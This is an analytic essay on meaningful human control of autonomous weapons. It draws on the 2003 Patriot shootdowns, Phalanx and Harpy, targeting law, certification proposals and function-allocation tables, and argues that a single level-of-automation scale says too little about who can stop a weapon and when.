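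The Phalanx in automatic mode and the Harpy in its final dive could both be at level 7 on the ten-level scale. But the ship's commander judges current conditions around the ship and can switch automatic mode off if an airliner approaches, while the people who launch a Harpy must predict conditions in a distant area up to nine hours ahead.

Weapons near the bottom of the scale can differ just as much. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who attacks a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy, rainy night. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander approved the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the release area, a computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses a switch without seeing the compound. A Predator crew also gives the command to release a weapon, but the crew can notice a school bus beside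 the target.

Ekelhof concludes that control in such missions is distributed among many people at different stages, and that the pilot's role makes sense only as part of this larger system. This describes current practice convincingly but does not show that the practice is adequate. If refugees move into the compound after the lawyers have approved the attack, the pilot cannot see them through the cloud, so distributed control protects them only if somebody else notices and reaches the pilot before the bomb falls.

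### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries had crews at their consoles when they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in 2003. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system to explain why the crews' presence did not prevent the shootdowns.

Patriot needs an operator's consent to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the operator can only veto a launch. The radar detects and classifies objects in both modes, and people are supposed to add outside information. They can also abort a missile in flight.

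The manufacturer's engineers had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to misclassify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to trust this mode, while reducing the experience and training of its crews.

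Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed the battery to defend itself against such a missile, so after accepting the classification, the crew had no reason under the rules to hold fire. Hawley writes that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any further launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, but they left the system in automatic mode. Soon afterwards, radio interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no ballistic missile to hit, and its seeker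 found the F-18.

Under the standby rule, no missile could leave until somebody gave an order. The director gave that order but did not know, or did not remember, that it would launch a missile. The decision to fire came from the software's false classification and a mode that somebody had selected earlier, although the rule seemed to restore management by consent.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that it had engaged an F-18. The ability to abort is of little use if the crew has no reason to doubt the target. The Pentagon already required "positive human control" of such systems, but in Hawley's experience this could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console.

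After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This restored a human decision before every launch, but a ballistic missile can arrive before a battery gets permission to fire. Hawley writes that the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and he still considers a highly automated mode necessary against a mass of incoming missiles. The Army later taught operators how to question the system's classifications, which addresses what went wrong more directly.

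### Judging each attack as it happens

Sharkey, who proposed five levels of human control, wants a person who knows the target area to deliberate at the time of the attack. The campaign group Article 36 also wants human control over each attack. In their paper for the group, Roff and Moyes base this requirement on Additional Protocol I, which requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to protect civilians. They infer that a commander close to the fighting must make a legal judgment about each attack, and that a general's orders for a whole campaign cannot replace it. In their view, a weapon therefore may not move from one attack to the next without a new human order.

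The strictness of this rule depends on what counts as one attack. An attack can include several strikes on several objects, and the law sets no exact limits on how far apart the strikes may be or how long the attack may last. Roff and Moyes fear that armed forces will define the term so broadly that a single approval covers a wide area for hours.

In their paper on meaningful human control, Roff and Moyes ask that a person start the attack while the information behind it is still relevant, and that a person, a process or another system be able to intervene in time. In a later article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff stresses that the original idea of meaningful human control never required a person to physically control the weapon.

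Suppose that, at the river crossing, shelling destroys a house at 1.20 and a rescue team brings a bulldozer. An operator with a clear video picture could recognise the bulldozer and call off the dive at 1.40. Sharkey's approach works well here as long as the link holds and the operator has time to look. If jamming cut the link, the munition would have to break off its attack, and the army would also lose attacks on real tanks.

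People also make mistakes at the last moment. The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA, 2018) reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan did more work before attacks, such as studying normal civilian activity in an area. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. CNA concludes that human control works best when it is applied across the whole targeting process. But people still made the final decision to fire in these operations, so the experience is better evidence for adding earlier human judgments than for removing the final one.

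### Setting limits beforehand

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon they cannot recall, because control over a weapon is different from control over every outcome. He compares such a weapon to a grenade. A soldier who throws one into a building controls the weapon, but not where each fragment goes.

Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop. They must understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, and choose a place, a time and target settings that make up for its weaknesses. His example is an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. Commanders might use it only at night or away from farmland. His argument excludes weapons that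 keep learning after launch.

By this standard, the officer at the river controlled the munition even if it destroyed the rescuers' bulldozer, because the officer knew about the weakness and took sensible precautions. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't provide a way to save the rescuers after 1.00.

A time limit reduces the risk of such changes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a civilian bulldozer enters the area in any ten-minute period, independently of what happened before. Over *n* such periods, the chance that at least one enters is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 2 per cent in 20 minutes, 6 per cent in an hour and 42 per cent in nine hours. With the same weapon and target settings, the same officer would have far less control over a nine-hour search than over a shorter one. Wood accepts that precautions must become more extensive as the time between release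 and impact grows.

Lena Trabucco, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, looks for human control in the weapon's design and the operation's planning as well as in the attack itself. Designers set limits on the weapon's behaviour, and planners decide whether to use it in a city, a desert or at sea. Designers also influence the operator's later judgment. A screen that shows a 95 per cent chance that the target is an enemy may prompt a different decision from one that shows a 5 per cent chance that it is not.

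In Trabucco's hypothetical case, a drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle that will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and requests permission to fire. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco argues that an inquiry should also examine the developers and the planner who authorised the drone to strike in remote areas.

An inquiry that did so could discover who allowed the drone to treat an unanswered request as permission, but it would still find that nobody had finished judging this particular attack. Trabucco does not claim that the stages together amount to meaningful control. In this case, good planning would have meant making the drone wait for an answer.

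Automation can also replace human judgment earlier in an attack. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers agents built on large language models that combine battlefield data. Such an agent might attribute a radar reading of 45 miles per hour and a camera reading of 38 to the same vehicle. It could also choose which sensor to consult next and determine when there is enough evidence to recommend a target. Davidovic argues that this leaves too little human judgment in that part of the process, and that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents there under current conditions.

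It is unclear how widely armed forces use agents in this way, though a US strategy of January 2026 calls for developing them for "campaign planning to kill chain execution". At the river, an agent might wrongly merge two reports and conclude that no civilians worked nearby. The officer would then base carefully chosen limits on a false description of the place.

Approvals can also become outdated. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes Israeli systems that "bank" targets before a conflict and use AI-enabled databases to track and update thousands of them. Someone may have assessed a building carefully when adding it to the bank, but a family could have moved in since.

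Wood argues that someone who merely follows a program's recommendations may have less control over an attack than someone who plans carefully and launches a weapon that nobody can recall. He may be right, but people can also be careless when they set a weapon's limits in advance. When the Army relied on Patriot's automatic mode, people were in the policy loop, but they misjudged the conditions in which the system's rules would work.

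### Certifying the machine

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that a hurried decision in combat is meaningful control. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes how American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones in 1994 and killed all 26 people on board. The pilots' last-minute check was a poor safeguard. She contrasts that case with the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where the mistake came long before weapon release. Planners had used faulty maps to locate a warehouse, and the review failed to catch the error.

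Cummings proposes certification at two points. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed forces would have to prove that the weapon identifies targets and responds to changing events better than people do in similar circumstances. She thought Tomahawk missiles already met this standard against well-mapped, fixed targets, but that the computer vision of 2019 was far too unreliable for moving ones. Newer software needs new tests, but it can be held to the same standard.

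For the river crossing, testers could count how often the munition attacks bulldozers and how often crews do when shown the same scenes. If crews wrongly attacked five bulldozers in 100 and the munition attacked two, leaving identification to the crews would put more civilians at risk. The munition in this example would fail the comparison, however, because testers already know that it often misidentifies bulldozers as targets.

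Even a munition that passed its tests could face a change they did not cover. For example, an ambulance might stop beside a real tank. The munition would identify the tank correctly, but somebody would still have to judge whether destroying it justified the danger to the people in the ambulance. Fixed targets have the same problem, because people can move into a targeted building.

Some weapons have a camera that lets a pilot redirect them just before impact. Cummings warns that pilots make mistakes under such time pressure, but a pilot who sees children outside the target building at least has a chance to act. Certification is a better substitute for this late check when neither the target nor its surroundings change much, so it suits a Phalanx firing at missiles over empty sea much better than a Harpy searching near a town.

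### What a regulator can overlook

A regulator who looks only at the final button press may credit the operator with a judgment that somebody else made. The F-16 pilot presses the button, but other people have decided that the compound is a lawful target. If their intelligence is wrong, requiring the pilot to press the button will not correct it.

The regulator may also mistake an action for a decision. The Patriot director's order came just before the launch and made it possible, so a simple record of the attack would show a human command where a decision to fire would be expected, but not that the director meant to prepare the launchers. An inquiry that relied on this record could blame the last person involved without examining the automatic mode, the training or the false track.

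Before switching on the Phalanx's automatic mode, a commander judges such things as whether only missiles are likely to come within range. A rule requiring a button press for every shot would not take that judgment into account.

A regulator who looks only at the level number might wrongly apply the same rule to the Phalanx and the Harpy, or to a munition that searches for 20 minutes and one that searches for nine hours. The number also stays the same if an army cuts its crews' training, as the US Army did before 2003. Two Patriot batteries in the same mode have the same level, even if one crew knows how to question a suspicious track and the other has learned only to trust it.

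## Ways to specify authority without a single scale

A weapon's level number leaves out what the crew can see, who switched the weapon into its current mode and what happens if the console fails. Researchers have proposed several fuller descriptions, which differ mainly in what the designer has to write down.

### Three answers instead of one number

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a machine by its task, its relationship to the operator and its sophistication, the same three dimensions that the War on the Rocks article separates. A toaster and a landmine differ only in their task, since both are simple mechanical devices that work with nobody in the loop once someone has set them.

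A designer could describe each task in an attack separately, replacing "autonomous missile" with something like "follows simple rules to home in by itself on a target that the pilot selected". In Williams and Scharre's NATO collection, Scharre compares autonomy to communications equipment. Aircraft carry different kinds for different purposes, but nobody calls an aircraft a "communications-enabled" platform.

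### People, phases and trade-offs

The Defense Science Board, which had urged the Pentagon to drop levels, offered to replace them with a framework of three "views". For the echelon view, the designer records which functions belong to the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander, and which of these a computer performs. The operator controls the vehicle and its sensors, the leader replans and coordinates several vehicles, and the commander assesses the whole situation. For the timeline view, the designer records how this division changes between the start, the main part and the end of a mission.

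The third view covers five trade-offs. For example, software that performs very well in expected conditions may perform badly in unexpected ones, and software that follows a plan efficiently may fail to detect that the plan no longer fits. More data can also overwhelm the people who use it. The Board reports that the Predator's growing output required 30 per cent more analysts, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot.

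The trade-offs are useful as warnings but hard to apply precisely. For example, the Board uses "impact" in one list to mean combining local and distant views, but in its table to mean the balance between centralised and distributed control.

### Functions and responsibilities

Function allocation treats people and machines as a team and divides the work between them. Canellas and Haga (2015) applied it to weapons in *Toward meaningful human control of autonomous weapons systems through function allocation*. They listed who performs each function in the three American categories of weapon and compared the lists with two definitions of meaningful human control, one from Article 36 and one from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They concluded that either definition would make all three categories illegal, because both require a person to control the engagement of targets, while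 in all three the weapon engages them.

This result depends on what "engage" covers. A homing missile steers itself to the target, but a pilot may have chosen the target and fired the missile. A designer would have to separate choosing the target, firing the missile and steering it before a regulator could rely on the comparison.

Canellas and Haga later recommended five requirements from the engineers Feigh and Pritchett for dividing functions between people and machines. The first is that each person or machine must be able to perform each of its functions, and the second is that it must be able to perform all of them together. An operator who has time to review one target but not three at once meets the first requirement but not the second. The other three are that the teamwork must be manageable, the division must suit changing conditions, and someone must have chosen the division deliberately.

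They also want designers to look for mismatches between authority and responsibility, such as the "double bind" that Olson describes.

### What each side needs from the other

Coactive design starts from how people and machines depend on each other. The designer breaks a job into tasks, lists the abilities each task needs, and rates every person or machine that could perform the task or help with it. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson uses four colours for these ratings, and the meaning of each colour depends on whether the person or machine is performing or helping.

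| Colour | Performing the task | Helping someone else perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Can make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not fully reliably | Can make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Can do only part of it | Must help, or the task will fail |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The designer uses these ratings to work out what each side must be able to observe, predict and direct. Suppose a gun's computer recognises missiles fairly reliably and an operator could catch some of its mistakes, so both are rated yellow. The operator then needs to see the evidence, know when the gun will fire and be able to correct the computer. If a missile is too fast for anyone to check, the operator's rating turns red. A better screen would not fix this, so the designer has to improve the software or restrict where the gun may fire.

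### A ship's gun, function by function

The Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the functions that the Phalanx combines, from search to cease-fire. The table below groups these functions into six categories for an imaginary gun of the same kind. In automatic mode, the console shows each target and the computer fires unless the operator vetoes the attack, so firing is at level 6 on the condensed version of the ten-level scale.

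The gun's radar detects a missile 9 kilometres away, the computer takes four seconds to classify and display it, and the gun opens fire when the missile is 1.8 kilometres away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the 7.2 kilometres in between in 24 seconds, which leaves the operator 20 seconds for review. At 900 metres per second, it covers that distance in eight seconds, which leaves four seconds for review. If two missiles arrive together, the operator has to review both in the same time.

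| Function | Who performs it | Who may change that | What triggers the change | Time for human review | Limits of area and duration | If the operator or console fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and detection | Computer | Commander | Order to use lookouts instead | Throughout the watch | 9 km in all directions, while the radar is on | Continues |
| Threat evaluation | Computer | Operator | Doubt about a label | 4 to 20 s | Approaching objects within the set speeds, while the radar is on | Continues, but cannot lead to automatic fire |
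| Tracking and aiming | Computer | Operator | Choice of another target | 4 to 20 s | Seaward side, while the gun is on | Continues |
| Firing | Computer, unless the operator vetoes | Commander | Order to enter or leave automatic mode | 4 to 20 s | Seaward side, within 1.8 km, for 30 minutes per order | Gun holds fire until a sailor takes over at the local panel |
| Kill assessment | Computer | Operator | Doubt about the result | 2 s between bursts | Same as firing | Stops |
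| Cease-fire | Computer or operator | Nobody | None | Throughout each burst | All directions, at all times | Gun stops firing at once |

For the last column, the designer must also decide how the gun will detect that its operator has failed. If the operator had to press a key once a minute, a collapse just after a press would go unnoticed for almost a minute, which is longer than either missile takes to arrive. During that time, the gun would fire with nobody able to veto it.

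The U.S. Navy can also connect the real Phalanx to a ship's wider combat system. The designer of a connected gun would have to record which commands the combat system may give it.

### Another gun at level 6

A second imaginary gun has the same radar, computer, console and veto as the first. It differs only in who may turn on automatic fire, where and for how long automatic fire is allowed, and what happens after a failure.

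| Rule for firing | First gun | Second gun |
|---|---|---|
| Who may turn on automatic mode | Commander | Commander or software |
| What triggers it | An order | An order, or two objects approaching at once |
| Area | Seaward side | All directions |
| Duration | 30 minutes per order | Until someone turns it off |
| If the operator or console fails | Holds fire | Keeps firing at whatever it classifies as a threat |

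Both guns are at level 6 for firing and have the same profile across sensing, analysis, decision and action. Scharre and Horowitz's three dimensions do not distinguish them either, because in automatic mode each gun performs the same task under the same fixed rules, with an operator on the loop.

If the console fails while a friendly aircraft is returning from the landward side, the first gun holds fire, but the second fires if the aircraft's speed and path match a missile's, and nobody at the console can stop it.

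The first gun is more dangerous for the ship if a real missile is coming. If the console fails just as the radar detects the missile, a sailor who needs 15 seconds to take over at the local panel will be ready nine seconds before a 300-metre-per-second missile comes within range of the gun. A missile at 900 metres per second hits the ship after 10 seconds, before the sailor can take over.

A captain in a crowded strait might prefer the first gun, and a captain under missile attack in the open ocean might prefer the second. Knowing the level of automation would not help either of them choose. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes settling such matters beforehand through "advance control directives", to make people morally and legally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The limits on area and duration also fit Wood's argument that people can control a weapon by setting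 conditions for its use.

### Is this too complex for a treaty or a crew?

The first gun's table has 36 entries, and its manual mode would need another table. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof objected even to the three dimensions, which are far simpler. She accepted that such distinctions may help engineers but thought them more precise than a legal text needs.

Canellas and Haga see more danger in vague rules. The campaign group Article 36 wants operators to have "adequate contextual information", while the International Committee for Robot Arms Control wants "full contextual and situational awareness". Each government or manufacturer could decide what these phrases require, so one designer might show the operator live video while another shows only a dot on a map.

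A treaty could avoid most of the complexity by requiring a table for every weapon but fixing only a few entries, such as the operator's power to stop an attack. It could also limit area and duration, as the UN experts' draft already does. But governments would have many tables to prepare. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries whose defensive systems had supervised autonomous modes.

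A crew on watch needs the screen to show only the current mode, who can change it, where the gun may fire and when the order expires, rather than all 36 entries. Puscas (2022) warns in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a simple display may hide a system's complexity without reducing it. The crew therefore has to learn the other entries in training, especially what happens after a failure. Puscas quotes John Hawley's view that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The operator in such a crew would have a formal veto but little practical ability to use it.

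### Can anyone verify the table?

An inspector can test many of the entries directly. The inspector could unplug the console to see whether the gun holds fire, and simulate targets on the landward side to see whether it stays within its limits. The inspector could also let an order expire, try to enter automatic mode from each panel, and time the gap between a target's appearance on the screen and the first shot. Both guns fire when nobody objects, so a test of the level alone would not distinguish them.

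The tests would cover only the software installed that day, and would not show how commanders use their authority. A commander who routinely renewed the 30-minute order, 48 times a day, would keep the gun in automatic mode permanently without breaking the rule. Inspectors could check the ship's records for this.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to outside inspection. A navy would not want an enemy to learn that its gun does not fire at missiles from the landward side, or how slowly an object must fly to escape attack. The navy's own reviewers could check these settings, but foreign inspectors might only be shown a demonstration with different ones. This would confirm that the limits can work, but not that the navy uses them.

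An accurate table also does not show how well each person or machine does its job, so it could not replace the certification that Mary Cummings proposed in Technology and Society. The first gun could follow every rule in its table and still misclassify a friendly aircraft as a missile.

### Do these methods lead to better designs?

Coactive design has the most impressive result, though it did not involve weapons. In 2013, a team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used it in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, where teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. The Florida team came first among the 26 teams that qualified, scoring 52 out of 60 points against the runner-up's 39.

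The team first tried to automate picking up the hose with a fixed script. This often failed because the robot could not tell whether it had gripped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let the operator preview, change, repeat or skip each step. In five runs of the hose task, the operator used 50 scripts and intervened in about half of them. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered every time.

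Operators moved individual joints of the robot's arm in only 1 per cent of arm commands, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without this option. A designer who judged controls by how often people used them might have removed it. The same reasoning could lead a navy to remove a gun's local panel, which matters mainly when the console fails.

The competition had no control group, so the winners may simply have been better engineers. Johnson concedes that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the method. The robot's operator had up to 30 minutes for each attempt, while a gun's operator may have four seconds.

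There is less evidence for weapons. Diplomats and researchers have used the three dimensions to discuss autonomy. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) introduced them to the UN talks, and a section of SIPRI's *Mapping development autonomy in weapon systems* calls autonomy "a three-dimensional concept". Neither shows that the dimensions improved a design. The Defense Science Board presented its framework as a "candidate" for the Pentagon to refine, and illustrated it with problems in existing aircraft, not with results from a system designed with it.

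Canellas and Haga wrote after the 2016 UN talks that they knew of no computer simulations of how people and autonomous weapons work together. In 2022, Puscas described coactive design and "dynamic task allocation" as approaches to designing interfaces. Dynamic task allocation gives people the riskiest and most morally important tasks. The Dutch control system for uncrewed boats comes closer to the gun's table, but it is still a concept.

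No study described here compared weapons designed from such tables with weapons designed from a level. A navy could start with a much cheaper experiment on its own reviewers. It could give all of them the same technical drawings of the second gun, add the gun's level for half of them and its full table for the other half, and count how many in each group notice that the gun keeps firing after its console fails.
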